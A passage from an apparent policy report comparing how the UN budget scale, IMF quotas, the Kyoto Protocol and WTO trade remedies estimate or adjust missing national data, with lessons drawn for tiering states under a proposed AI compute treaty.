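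It decided to replace the market rates of Iran and Lebanon for 2018 to 2022 and of Venezuela for 2017 to 2022 with the annual price-adjusted rate of exchange. This rate adjusts a currency's value each year for the difference between inflation in that country and in the United States. Suppose a currency starts at 100 to the dollar, and prices then double at home while rising 5% in the United States. The adjusted rate is 100 × 2 ÷ 1.05, or about 190. A national income of 2 trillion units is worth $20 billion at the old rate and $10.5 billion at the new one.

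One member of the Committee wanted the operational rate for Iran. The Committee also left Sudan and South Sudan on market rates, although its comparison showed that other rates would change their income figures. It gave no specific reason in its report, which is a weakness of deciding case by case.

Lebanon's share of the budget fell from 0.036% to 0.022% and Venezuela's from 0.175% to 0.069%, while Iran's rose slightly, from 0.371% to 0.386%. The new exchange rates account for only part of these changes. Venezuela's economy, for instance, had been shrinking by an average of 15% a year in real terms.

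Venezuela's case also shows that the UN can convert the same income at different rates. For the 2022–2024 scale, the Committee used operational rates for Venezuela's income in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Those years also fell within the longer base period of the next scale, but this time the Committee used the price-adjusted rate for them.

### What appeals achieve

Three members appealed in 2024, all over exchange rates. Iran wrote two letters and sent its deputy foreign minister, who explained the country's several exchange rates and argued that the market rate distorted its income. Iran asked the Committee to use the operational rate instead, which gave a lower income. The Committee agreed to drop the market rate but chose a substitute that gave a higher income than the operational rate.

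Lebanon's diplomats described its exchange rates and financial crisis. They pointed out that the World Bank had moved the country to a lower income category, the government had limited cash withdrawals, and the central bank had lost almost two-thirds of its hard-currency reserves. Lebanon did better than Iran because its income was lower at the price-adjusted rate than at the operational rate.

Three appeals are too few to estimate a success rate, and it is unclear how much they affected the outcomes. The Committee had already identified Iran and Lebanon through its own tests, so it would have reviewed their rates anyway. Venezuela got a new rate without appealing.

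The Committee refused Libya, which its tests had not picked out. Libya's problem came mainly from the revised figures it had sent the Division, which changed both the level and the growth of its national income and raised its share of world income from 0.033% to 0.054%. Its share of the budget more than doubled, from 0.018% to 0.040%, even though its economy had been shrinking. At the 2024 charge, its annual payment would rise from about $570,000 to $1.26 million. Kuwait and Lebanon, by contrast, gained from correcting their data under the Montreal Protocol. A government in Libya's position might prefer to leave an old estimate in place, and the UN has no penalty that would deter it from doing so.

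The Committee also faced a dispute over which territory counts toward which country. One member proposed moving the data for Mayotte from France to the Comoros and the data for the Golan Heights from Israel to Syria, along with several similar changes. The member also wanted the Committee to use Russia's latest census, and to take Ukraine's figures from the IMF, arguing that those from Ukraine's statistics service were unreliable. The census count affects Russia's income per person, which had just risen above the world average in the three-year calculation, ending Russia's discount there. Another member objected that the census included Crimea, contrary to Assembly resolutions.

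The rest of the Committee did not support the proposal, and too few members were present for a vote. The UN department that includes the Division said it followed Assembly resolutions and guidance from the UN's lawyers. A treaty's technical body would probably need similar instructions to decide where to count chips in disputed territory, because it could hardly settle a question of sovereignty itself.

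### South Sudan and the cost of an error

South Sudan is among the UN members whose income is hardest to estimate. Between 2017 and 2022, prices in its currency doubled every year on average. Its economy did not grow in real terms, but its output in dollars grew by 33.6% a year because the exchange rate fell more slowly than prices rose.

Using these dollar figures, the formula put South Sudan's share of world income at 0.016%, up from 0.006% in the previous scale. Its income per person was $1,363, about 12% of the world average, so the discount for poorer members removed roughly 71% of its share and left a rate of 0.005%, up from 0.002%. The Committee had seen that an inflation-adjusted exchange rate would produce a lower income, but kept the market rate. At the 2024 charge, the increase cost South Sudan about $95,000 a year.

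Somalia's share of world income rose more than fivefold between the two scales, from 0.002% to 0.010%. Almost all of the increase must have come from new figures for the size of its economy. The United Nations report of 2024 attributes it to growth above the world average, but Somalia's output in dollars grew 5.9% a year and the world's 4.7%, which over three years would have raised its share by only about 3%. Somalia's rate rose only from 0.001% to 0.002%, because the minimum had raised its earlier rate and the discount lowered the new one.

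Many other errors do not change what a member pays, because the scale sets minimum and maximum rates. Bangladesh had 0.46% of world income but paid 0.01% of the UN budget, the maximum for a least developed country, and would have paid the same if the Division had misjudged its income by half. In the 2024 calculation, the formula raised 14 members to the minimum, and eight were at the maximum for least developed countries.

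Errors matter more near the world average, where the discount ends. In the six-year calculation, a country with an income of $11,400 per person, just below the $11,473 threshold, got a discount of about 0.5%. A country with $11,500 got no discount and paid a 13.6% surcharge to fund other countries' discounts. An error of less than 1% in income could therefore change a country's contribution by about 14%. Tier thresholds would have a similar effect, so a technical body would do best to focus on states near a threshold and accept rough estimates for the rest.

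### Fixed for three years

Rule 160 of the Assembly's rules of procedure bars a general revision of the scale for at least three years, unless it is clear that members' relative capacity to pay has changed substantially. A recession that hit every member equally would not justify an early revision, because it would leave their relative capacity unchanged.

If the Division discovers an error after the Assembly has approved a scale, the member normally keeps paying the wrong rate until the period ends. Suppose the Division overestimated a country's 2021 income by 20%. That year makes up a third of the three-year average and a sixth of the six-year one, so its weight in the current scale is about a quarter. The country's income in the formula is therefore about 5% too high, and it overpays until the end of 2027. If the next scale follows the same pattern, it will use averages for 2020 to 2025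 and 2023 to 2025. The corrected 2021 figure will have a weight of only a twelfth, and a correction to the 2018 figure will have no effect.

Neither case leads to a refund, because the method has no step for settling past differences. If Libya's revised data are right, it probably paid too little from 2022 to 2024 and does not have to pay the difference. The problem is general, because most statistical offices publish a provisional figure, then a revised one, then a final one. According to the 2017 United Nations report, recalculating an approved scale with the revised data gave significantly different results.

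Some members of the Committee therefore want to recalculate the scale every year. The formula would stay fixed for three years, but before the second and third years the Division would drop the oldest year of data and add the newest. The Committee first considered this in 1997. Supporters argue that rates would follow members' real circumstances more closely, especially after a war, a natural disaster or a pandemic. They say revised data would be used sooner, and large jumps between scales might be split into smaller ones. They also point out that the UN now has an annual budget.

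Opponents reply that governments would find it harder to plan their budgets, and that the Assembly would have to approve a new scale each year. The UN would have to bill members for peacekeeping at least twice a year, for at most six months at a time, which could leave it short of cash. Other international organisations that use the UN scale would have to adjust, and the Assembly might need to amend rule 160.

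These objections concern cost and predictability, not whether annual rates would be more accurate. The gain in accuracy might still be smaller than supporters expect, because the data for the newest year always contain the most estimates. In both 2024 and 2025 the Committee decided to study the question further. It scheduled its next session for June 2026, and the 2025–2027 scale is still in force.

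One reason for freezing the figures would be weaker for a compute treaty. UN budget shares must total 100%, so the Assembly cannot lower one member's rate without raising others'. If the treaty's thresholds were fixed numbers of chips, moving one state to a lower tier would not change any other state's tier.

The delay would also do far more harm when classifying states by AI compute. In 2027 members will pay according to incomes from 2022 and earlier. World output in dollars grew by 4.7% a year in the period behind the current scale, or about 26% over five years. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.6 times a year, AI compute would grow about 119-fold in the same time. Even a one-year freeze could leave some states in the wrong tier for most of the year, so the treaty would need a way to reclassify a state between annual reviews.

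## IMF quotas: filling data gaps in a formula that does not decide by itself

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, also needs economic figures for every member, including those that send none. The UN bills each member for the amount its formula produces, whereas IMF members treat their own formula's result as a starting point for negotiation. The figures, even accurate ones, therefore have less influence at the IMF, and a bad estimate does less damage.

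A quota is roughly a member's shareholding in the Fund. According to *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), it determines how much the member pays in, how much it can borrow and how much it receives when the IMF issues special drawing rights, a reserve asset that supplements members' own reserves. It also determines most of the member's votes. The rest are basic votes, which make up 5.5% of the total and are divided equally among all members. The United States has 17.4% of quotas and 16.5% of votes, while Namibia has 0.04% of quotas and 0.07% of votes.

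A larger quota costs a member money but gives it more votes and the right to borrow more, so members generally want one. In a compute treaty whose higher tiers carried only duties, states would want to be placed in a lower tier.

### The 2008 formula

The IMF's *2019 Quota Data Update* (2021) gives the formula that members agreed in 2008:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

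Each variable is the country's percentage of the world total. GDP is a three-year average of output, weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Openness is a five-year average of what a country receives from and pays to the rest of the world, excluding investment and loans. Variability measures how much the country's receipts and capital flows fluctuated over 13 years, as a sign of its vulnerability to shocks. Reserves are the average official holdings during the latest year.

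The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, reduces large shares and raises small ones. The staff then rescale the results to total 100%. On data through 2017, China had 16.6% of world GDP, 11.0% of openness, 10.7% of variability and 28.9% of reserves. Its weighted sum was 14.65%, which compression and rescaling reduced to 13.4%. The same calculation would raise a small country's weighted sum of 0.1% to about 0.12%.

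### The order of sources

The staff work mainly from two databases. International Financial Statistics contains the figures that central banks and statistical offices report to the IMF. The World Economic Outlook database contains the estimates and forecasts of the country desks, the staff economists who follow each country. The statistical appendix to the IMF's *Quotas—Data Update and Simulations* (2016) describes how the staff combined them. For GDP in 2012 to 2014, the procedure was roughly this:

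1. Use the reported figure if there is one.
2. If the country's reports stop too early, take the last reported figure and apply the growth rates from the forecast database.
3. If the last reported figure is for 2009 or earlier, discard it and use the forecast database's own figure.
4. If the forecast database has nothing either, look in recent staff reports on the country or ask its desk.

The UN also starts with members' own figures, but it turns to other organisations before making an estimate.

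Step 2 avoids the false jumps that could appear when switching between the two databases, which differed widely for some members. Suppose a country reported a GDP of $50 billion for 2013 and nothing for 2014, while the forecast database has $55 billion for 2013 and $57.2 billion for 2014. Inserting the $57.2 billion would make the economy appear to grow by 14%, although the desk's estimate is 4%. Applying the 4% to the reported figure gives $52 billion. But if the $50 billion was too low, the error stays in the series, which is a good reason to discard old reports under step 3. A limit of about five years may be reasonable for GDP, but AI compute grows so fast that a treaty would have to discard old reports after months.

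The staff also set a cutoff date for new data, which was 31 January 2016 for figures through 2014 and 31 January 2019 for figures through 2017. This treats all members equally and stops a government from sending a convenient revision during negotiations. The drawback is that the newest figures in an August 2016 paper were for 2014.

In the 2016 appendix, nearly a third of members needed some estimate of GDP:

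| Source of GDP figures | Members |
|---|---|
| Reported figures | 131 |
| Last reported figure extended with forecast-database growth rates | 37 |
| Forecast database only | 18 |
| In neither database | 3 |

The last group consisted of Somalia, Syria and Nauru, which had joined in April 2016, after the cutoff. Reporting of international payments was improving, and the number of members whose data came entirely from their own reports rose from 139 for 2010–14 to 159 for 2013–17.

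One of the rules for payments data can favour a country that stops reporting. If the forecast database has only the balance of a country's foreign income and transfers, the staff carry forward the last reported receipts and payments, then raise one of them until the difference matches. Suppose the country last reported receipts of 50 and payments of 40, and the balance has since gone from a surplus of 10 to a deficit of 5. The staff leave receipts at 50 and raise payments to 55. The total, which counts toward openness, rises from 90 to 105, even if the balance fell because receipts collapsed. The effect on a quota is probably tiny, but drafters of a compute treaty should check their gap-filling rules for similar biases.

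The staff do not always follow the order of sources. In 2016 they used forecast-database figures for Thailand's GDP because these were more up to date than the reported ones. In the 2019 update, the desks reviewed the complete dataset, and the staff could replace a figure if the discrepancy was large and the desk's data were more reliable. They did this for the GDP of seven members whose recent revisions had not yet reached the database of reported figures. One was Ghana, whose calculated share rose by 18% in that update, almost entirely because of GDP. If the staff had followed the order strictly, Ghana would probably have waited at least another year for much of that increase.

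### Syria and Somalia

Syria stopped reporting in 2010, and the forecast database had no GDP figure for it, so IMF staff repeated the 2010 figure for 2011 to 2014. They were still using it in the update that ran through 2017. Because civil war broke out in 2011, the true figure was almost certainly much lower.

Repeating a figure amounts to assuming that the economy has neither grown nor shrunk. The error compounds, as two imaginary countries show. Both had a GDP of 100 in 2010 and then stopped reporting:

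| | Shrinks 10% a year | Grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the database, either period | 100 | 100 |
| True average, 2012–14 | 73 | 116 |
| True average, 2015–17 | 53 | 134 |

For the later period, the database lists the shrinking country's GDP at almost twice its true value and the growing country's at only three-quarters. At the IMF, the shrinking country therefore keeps votes it would otherwise lose. In a compute treaty, the error would nearly always understate a state's compute, because most states' compute is growing.

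A country's share can still fall when its figure is repeated, because the rest of the world keeps growing. Syria's calculated share fell from 0.192% on data through 2013 to 0.182% a year later.

The staff had no usable series for Somalia, and for years they relied on data from the 11th Review of quotas, which ended in the late 1990s. The 2016 update drew instead on a 2015 staff report that covered only 2013 and 2014, and the staff assumed that the figures for every earlier year were the same as those for 2013. The update may still have used some of the old data, because the same appendix describes Somalia's output at purchasing power parity as an estimate based on its share in the 11th Review.

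Filling the earlier years with one number lowers the calculated variability. The staff compare each year with the average of that year and its two neighbours, which gives eleven comparisons over 13 years. If every year from 2002 to 2013 is identical, ten of the eleven differences are zero. One of the world's most fragile economies would then count as one of the most stable, and the formula would reduce its share. In the 2019 update, the staff avoided this problem for Syria by calculating variability only from 2005 to 2010, the years for which they had data.

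### Venezuela before and after 2026

In the 2019 update, IMF staff replaced Venezuela's reported GDP with the figure from the forecast database, because distorted official exchange rates had "grossly inflated" the reported one. The UN dealt with a similar distortion by choosing a different exchange rate. Neither body had to find that Venezuela had acted in bad faith, which makes such a replacement much easier to agree on than a penalty. On data through 2017, Venezuela's calculated share was 0.35%, down from 0.47% three years earlier.

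The replacement also had weaknesses. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *IMF to use official Venezuelan data for the first time* that the IMF had not formally reviewed Venezuela's economy on the ground since 2004, and that its assessments came to rely entirely on staff projections. The IMF and Venezuela then had no dealings for seven years. Dealings resumed in April 2026, after members with a majority of the votes had established relations with the government, according to the IMF's *International Monetary and Financial Committee Press Briefing* (2026).

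Official figures for Venezuela are becoming available again. La República's *El FMI utilizará algunos datos oficiales venezolanos en su informe* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, reports that the IMF will use some of them in the World Economic Outlook. *Personal del FMI visitará Venezuela en diciembre* (Padilla, 2026) reports that an IMF mission is due in Caracas this December to discuss technical help, including with statistics. If the staff still take Venezuela's GDP from the forecast database, the official data will indirectly affect the country's calculated share. If updates follow their earlier timetable, the October 2026 forecasts would first be used in the update that covers data through 2025.

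These cases suggest a weakness in using country desks as the fallback. A desk gets much of its information from the government, so when relations break down, its own estimates deteriorate along with the reported figures. A compute treaty would need at least one fallback source that doesn't depend on the state's cooperation, such as chip suppliers' sales records.

It would also need to publish how it had filled each gap. The IMF's list of quota publications, last revised in December 2025, includes explanatory papers for the 2019 and 2020 data updates, but only data for the later ones. The latest one listed, from September 2025, extends the database through 2023 (IMF, 2025). A government that wanted to challenge another member's figure would need to know whether that figure was reported, extrapolated or repeated from 2010.

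### From a calculated share to an actual quota

An error in a calculated share can affect a quota only after several decisions. Members must review quotas at least every five years, but a change requires 85% of the votes. If they agree on an increase, they can distribute it in proportion to existing quotas, by the formula, or to selected countries on other grounds. Colodenco and colleagues cite an estimate that, on average, 70% of past increases went to members in proportion to their existing quotas. Each member then has to consent to its own increase and pay for it.

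Suppose members raise total quotas by 50%, and distribute 70% of the increase in proportion to existing quotas and 30% by the formula. One member has 0.20% of quotas. Its calculated share should also be 0.20%, but the staff have put it at 0.30%. Its new share of quotas is

(0.20 + 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30)) ÷ 1.5 = 0.21%

The staff overestimated the calculated share by half, and the member's actual share rose by only a twentieth.

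The error would have had no effect in the latest review, the 16th, because members agreed in December 2023 to raise quotas by 50% and to distribute the whole increase in proportion to existing quotas. The United States still had not ratified the increase by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. In May the IMF's Executive Board gave members another six months to consent, until 15 November. The extension also covered increases under the 14th Review, which members had approved in 2010.

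### What the buffer costs

The same decisions that keep bad data from changing quotas also keep good data from changing them. China's actual share is 6.4%, which happens to be what the formula gave on data through 2005. Its calculated share has since more than doubled:

| Data through | China's calculated share |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 6.4% |
| 2008 | 7.9% |
| 2014 | 12.0% |
| 2017 | 13.4% |
| 2022 | 14.6% |

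Using 2022 data, Colodenco and colleagues report a calculated quota share of 14.8% for the United States, against an actual share of 17.4%, and 4.3% for Japan, against 6.5%. The gap is at most 0.1 percentage points for 142 of the 190 members they analyse, so the distortion is concentrated in a few large economies. China's gap of 8.2 points is about 45 times Syria's entire calculated share in 2016. Any mistake the staff made about Syria would therefore have mattered far less than the members' failure to act on broadly sound figures for China.

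The reason is largely the 85% rule. If quotas followed the formula exactly, the United States would have 14% of the votes, less than the 15% it needs to block a decision alone, so adopting those quotas would require it to vote to give up its veto.

There are legitimate reasons not to apply the formula mechanically. Doing so would take 0.6 percentage points from the poorest quarter of members, which governments have said they want to protect. The formula is also not entirely neutral. Colodenco and colleagues cite research finding that its designers in 1944 chose the variables and weights to fit a political bargain. Colodenco and colleagues want a new formula that gives more weight to GDP, especially at purchasing power parity. Members have agreed to work on a replacement, according to the IMF (2026), but the 2008 formula was still current in April.

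A compute treaty could copy the IMF's buffer by letting members vote on every change of tier, but the states with the most compute would probably have enough influence to block their own reclassification. Requiring each state's consent would be worse, because a government may agree to a larger quota for the votes it brings but has little reason to agree to more inspections. It might work better to let verified figures change a state's tier automatically and have members vote only when the technical body has had to estimate. Even then, a state that expected to win the vote could gain by withholding its figures.

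## The Kyoto Protocol: conservative adjustments to emissions figures

Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, deliberately filled gaps in a state's data with figures less favourable to that state, whereas the UN and the IMF try to use the most likely figure.

The Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries and former communist states. For its first commitment period, 2008 to 2012, each state's limit was a fixed number of tonnes, usually calculated from its 1990 emissions. A state that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to average 92% of that level received 460 million permits for the five years, one per tonne. States could trade emissions with one another to meet their targets, according to the secretariat of the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC).

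A government could therefore gain if its inventory, the yearly account of emissions by source, left some emissions out. Suppose this state emitted 470 million tonnes over the five years but omitted 20 million from its inventories. It would appear to have met its target with 10 million permits to spare. If it sold them, the buyer could emit another 10 million tonnes. For the base year, a government could gain if its inventory overstated emissions, because higher base-year emissions brought more permits.

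### From a gap to a replacement figure

Article 5.2 of the Protocol requires states to estimate their emissions with agreed methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It provides for adjustments when states do not use these methods. Governments set out the adjustment procedure in decision 20/CMP.1 and related decisions at a meeting in Montreal in late 2005. The texts are in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006).

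Each inventory was reviewed by a team of experts who served in a personal capacity and could not be nationals of the state under review. The team had 25 weeks from the inventory's due date to send the government a list of problems, and the government then had six weeks to explain them or supply a better estimate. The team could calculate an adjustment only if this did not resolve the problems, and it had to send the adjustment within eight weeks of the government's reply. The government then had four weeks to accept or reject it, and silence counted as acceptance.

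The burden of proof was on the state, so reviewers had to assume that it had not followed the agreed methods if it did not supply the data they needed to check an estimate. This assumption was milder than an adverse inference because it concerned the method, not the size of the emissions. Secrecy was a weak excuse for withholding data, since reviewers had to protect anything a state submitted as confidential, even after they left the team.

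The guidance ranks five ways to calculate the replacement:

1. Multiply an activity figure, such as tonnes of coal burned, by a default rate of emissions from the IPCC.
2. Extend the state's own earlier estimates of the same source.
3. Extend those estimates in line with a related figure, such as GDP or population.
4. Work from another gas or source in the same inventory, for example by deriving methane from carbon dioxide.
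5. Apply the average rate from a group of similar countries.

The review team replaced only the faulty part of an estimate. If a state had counted its cattle correctly but used the wrong rate of methane per animal, the team kept the count and changed the rate. It normally adjusted only the latest year. If a state's missing source was first discovered in the third year of the period, the team would usually not have adjusted the first two years unless the state recalculated them itself.

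### Moving the figure against the state

These methods give a roughly neutral estimate. The team then multiplied it by a conservativeness factor, which depended on how uncertain estimates of that kind of source usually are:

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Value used for the band | Factor in the base year | Factor in a commitment year |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 7% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| over 10%, up to 30% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
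| over 30%, up to 50% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| over 50%, up to 100% | 75% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| over 100% | 150% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

For carbon that forests absorb, the two columns of factors swap places. In the first commitment period, carbon dioxide from power stations had a factor of 1.06 in a commitment year, while nitrous oxide from the same stations, which is much harder to estimate, had 1.37. In 2014, the UNFCCC was working on an update for the second period.

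The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that suits quantities that cannot fall below zero. If the neutral estimate is the middle of that distribution, true emissions in a commitment year will be below the adjusted figure three times out of four. The method is therefore cautious but well short of a worst case. The commitment-year factors fit a simple formula:

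factor = (1 + *u*)^0.344

Here *u* is the value used for the band, so a value of 75% gives a factor of 1.75^0.344, or 1.21. The exponent is 0.674 ÷ 1.96, which follows if *u* marks the upper end of a 95% range. The base-year factors are the inverses of these factors.

Suppose a state omits a source in the 50–100% band that really emits 10 million tonnes a year, in the base year and ever since, and that the reviewers' neutral estimate is exactly right. The target is again 92%. For the base year the team would count 8.2 million tonnes, which gives the state fewer permits. For each commitment year it would count 12.1 million, which means the state needs more. If the team had used 1.21 in both periods, the extra permits would have offset most of the extra emissions. Over five years, in millions of tonnes, the possible outcomes are:

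| Treatment of the source | Permits received | Emissions counted | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the base year but omitted afterwards | 46.0 | 0 | +46.0 |
| Reported accurately throughout | 46.0 | 50.0 | −4.0 |
| Adjusted in the commitment years only | 46.0 | 60.5 | −14.5 |
| Adjusted throughout | 37.7 | 60.5 | −22.8 |

Reviewers never adjusted a figure in the state's favour. If a government had overstated its emissions for 2008, the reviewers left the figure unchanged.

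### Accepting, revising or disputing an adjustment

A state that accepted an adjustment to a commitment year could still replace it with its own revised estimate, provided it submitted the estimate no later than its inventory for 2012 and a review team accepted it. An adjustment to the base year became final once the state's total of permits was settled, so a state that later found good records for 1990 could not use them. Governments presumably wanted to avoid changing that total after trading had begun.

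If a state rejected an adjustment, the enforcement branch of the Protocol's Compliance Committee decided the matter. Its ten members had legal experience and sat as individuals. The branch had 12 weeks to decide and could call on outside experts. If the members could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from states on the Protocol's list of industrialised countries and a majority of those from other states. States could not appeal against a ruling on an adjustment. They could appeal only against a finding that they had missed their emissions target, and only on the ground that they had been denied due process.

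### When adjustments ended access to trading

Large adjustments could also cost a state its access to emissions trading and to the Protocol's two schemes for earning credits from projects. The limits are in decision 15/CMP.1, which UNFCCC published with the other Montreal decisions. A state failed the reporting requirements for trading if any of these applied:

- Adjustments raised its emissions for a single year more than 7% above the total it had submitted.
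- The yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the commitment period.
- Reviewers adjusted the same key source, one that made up at least 2% of its emissions, in three subsequent years. A state was exempt if it had asked the Compliance Committee for help before the period began and was receiving it.
- Its inventory was more than six weeks late.
- It left out a source that had made up at least 7% of its emissions in the last reviewed inventory to include it.

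The running total was meant to catch persistent moderate errors. A state with adjustments of 4.5% every year would never exceed the 7% limit, but its total would reach 22.5 at the fifth review.

The conservativeness factor could itself push a state over a limit. If the state in the example had submitted a total of 150 million tonnes without the missing source, a neutral estimate of 10 million would add 6.7%, and the state would keep its trading rights. The adjusted figure of 12.1 million would add 8.1%, which is over the limit.

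### Slovakia and Kazakhstan

Slovakia disputed several small adjustments in 2012. UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012) describes 14 of them, which together added 0.8% to the country's emissions in both 2008 and 2009. Nine concerned road transport, where Slovakia had used a standard computer model without explaining the values it entered. The other five concerned industrial gases from foam, fire extinguishers, aerosols and solvents. Slovakia had reported no such emissions. The reviewers thought this unlikely, because the activities were common in most developed countries and took place in neighbouring countries with similar economies.

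At a hearing in July 2012, Slovakia explained its transport model, and the enforcement branch dropped the nine road adjustments. Slovakia accepted the other five. The branch's expert advisers said that Slovakia could have avoided the adjustments by answering adequately during the review. The branch also found faults in Slovakia's national system for compiling its inventory, but according to UNFCCC (2013) these did not affect the country's right to trade. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Non-compliance procedure of Slovakia under the Kyoto Protocol* reports that the branch closed the case after considering the country's next annual report.

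Reviewers under a compute treaty might reason the same way about a state that reported no large AI data centres when similar neighbours had several. But the inference would be weaker, because nearly every rich country uses aerosols, while a few large data centres can hold most of a region's chips.

Kazakhstan's dispute involved far more emissions. In a review of its 2017 inventory, which fell in the second commitment period (2013 to 2020), the team again recommended 14 adjustments. Kazakhstan contested one, for coking coal, which steelmakers turn into coke. UNFCCC's *Preliminary decision on a disagreement whether to apply an adjustment to inventories* (2019) gives the effect of that adjustment on the national total:

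| Year | Submitted (million tonnes) | Adjusted (million tonnes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 309.1 | 327.1 | 5.8% |
| 2014 | 314.8 | 343.1 | 9.0% |
| 2015 | 298.1 | 306.9 | 3.0% |

Kazakhstan argued that coal used to make coke was a raw material and belonged in the industrial part of the inventory. It also thought the adjustments varied too much from year to year, since steel production had not changed so sharply. It said its newer inventory had corrected the coal figures for 2014 and 2015. The reviewers replied that Kazakhstan had sent no revised figures for 2013 or 2014 during the review, and had not accounted for nearly a third of the coal in its revised 2015 figure. The advisers added that the adjustments covered only the missing part of the emissions, which could vary even if the total did not.

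The branch upheld the adjustment in April 2019 and, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on the questions of implementation with respect to Kazakhstan* (2023), confirmed it that June. Kazakhstan could still submit a revised estimate with its 2022 inventory or earlier. One of the two experts advising the branch had been on the review team whose work was in dispute, an obvious weakness in the procedure that also affected Slovakia's case.

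The branch also ruled in June 2019 that Kazakhstan did not qualify for trading because it lacked a registry for permits, its national inventory system was inadequate, and information on forestry and permits was missing. The branch did not cite the size of the adjustments as a reason, although the coking coal adjustment for 2014 alone exceeded the first period's 7% limit.

The oldest of the disputed figures was six years out of date by the time the ruling was final. A compute treaty with similar delays would need a rule on which figure counts during a dispute.

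### Is a biased estimate a penalty?

Decision 20/CMP.1 describes adjustments as a way to correct the accounts and an incentive for states to submit complete and accurate inventories. A state could still object that an estimate expected to be too high is effectively a fine. The amounts can resemble a fine. When a state exceeded its limit, the Protocol deducted 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each excess tonne, a 30% penalty. The highest conservativeness factor, 1.37, raised the estimate for a missing source by 37%, even if the state was within its limit. A state that reported an equally uncertain source by the approved method had no factor applied.

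The usual defence is that the factor only removes what a state would gain by not reporting. This depends on what the state knows. Suppose several states have each left out a source, and the neutral estimate for each is 10 million tonnes. States that know they emit less will report their data, while those that know they emit more will withhold theirs and accept the estimate. The states that don't report will then be mostly high emitters, so the neutral estimate will be too low for them on average.

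A factor of 1.21 raises an estimate of 10 million tonnes to 12.1 million. A government that emits 11 million is then better off reporting, but one that emits 15 million can avoid accounting for 2.9 million by not reporting. If the distribution is right, half of all governments would gain from not reporting under a neutral estimate, and a quarter would gain under the 75th percentile. The defence is therefore only partly right. Removing the gain completely would require an estimate near the top of the range, which would be much harsher on a government that had made an honest mistake.

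The argument also depends on the state having the data or being able to collect them. That was mostly reasonable to expect under Kyoto, because adjustments applied only to industrialised countries, which had to maintain a national system for compiling inventories. It would be less reasonable to expect of a government that cannot count its chips. Such a government would first need time and help of the kind the Montreal Protocol offered.

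A small upward bias would also matter more with tiers than it did under Kyoto, where a slightly high estimate meant a state needed slightly more permits. The state in the opening example had between 350,000 and 600,000 H100-equivalents, and the threshold was 500,000. If that is a 95% range and the distribution is log-normal, the 75th percentile, which Kyoto used, is about 503,000. The state would take on all the duties of the higher tier because its estimate was about 3,000 H100-equivalents over the threshold.

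### What the Paris Agreement kept and dropped

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's negotiated limits with targets that each state sets for itself. Article 13 and the detailed rules that governments adopted in 2018 keep national inventories, IPCC methods and international expert teams in the review system. States can still answer questions before a team publishes its report.

The main feature of the Kyoto system that the Paris Agreement drops is the adjustment. A review team that finds a missing source can recommend that the state include it in future, but cannot put its own figure in the state's accounts. The Agreement therefore has no conservativeness factors, and no enforcement branch to rule on disputes about them. One reason is that it does not issue permits based on past emissions, so a replacement figure would have much less effect. A system for nearly every country probably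 also had to be gentler, and Article 13 requires reviews to be non-punitive and to respect national sovereignty.

States now report every two years. The first reports were due by the end of 2024 and the second are due by 31 December 2026, although the least developed countries and small island states can report at their discretion. Other developing countries that lack capacity can also use less demanding versions of some rules. They have to explain why, but reviewers may not question whether they need the concession. If a state misses a mandatory report, a separate committee can start a dialogue with it, recommend an action plan or issue a finding of fact, but it cannot impose a penalty.

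To trade emission reductions under the Paris Agreement, a state must have submitted its latest required inventory, but the agreement has no equivalent of Kyoto's 7% limit on errors. This milder review might be enough for states far below a compute treaty's lowest threshold.

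## WTO trade remedies and Atlantic tuna: rules against parties that withhold data

Kyoto's reviewers used the same conservative factors whether a government had hidden its data or never collected them. Trade investigators, however, may treat a party less favourably because it refused to answer, within limits that World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings have set since 2001. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna has a simpler rule that needs no estimate. A member that does not report its catch of a species may not keep any of that species until it reports.

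### Deciding on the facts available

A government can put an extra duty on imports that harm its own industry if they are dumped (sold by foreign companies below their normal price) or subsidised by a foreign government. To calculate the duty, an investigating authority such as the US Department of Commerce needs the exporters' prices, costs and sales records, but it cannot force a company abroad to hand them over.

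Under Article 6.8 of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement (formally the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*), the investigating authority may decide on the "facts available" if a party refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it within a reasonable period or significantly impedes the investigation. Article 12.7 of the WTO's Subsidies Agreement is almost identical, and it also applies to governments that do not answer questions about their subsidies.

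The choice of facts can greatly change the dumping margin. Suppose an exporter sells steel for $100 a tonne abroad and $110 at home, which is a margin of 10%. If the exporter conceals the home price, the authority may have little to use except the complaint that started the case. That complaint comes from the exporter's competitors, who want a high duty. If they put the home price at $150, the margin becomes 50%.

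Annex II of the Anti-Dumping Agreement sets conditions for using other information when a party withholds data. The authority must specify at the start what information it needs and warn the party what will happen if it does not supply it. It should not disregard imperfect information if the party has acted to the best of its ability. If it rejects evidence, it must explain why and let the party respond. It must use secondary sources, including the complaint, with "special circumspection" and check them against independent sources where practicable. Under the annex, a party that withholds information may still end up with a less favourable result than if it had cooperated, and most of the litigation has been about how much less favourable that result can be.

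### Late answers and a partner who would not help

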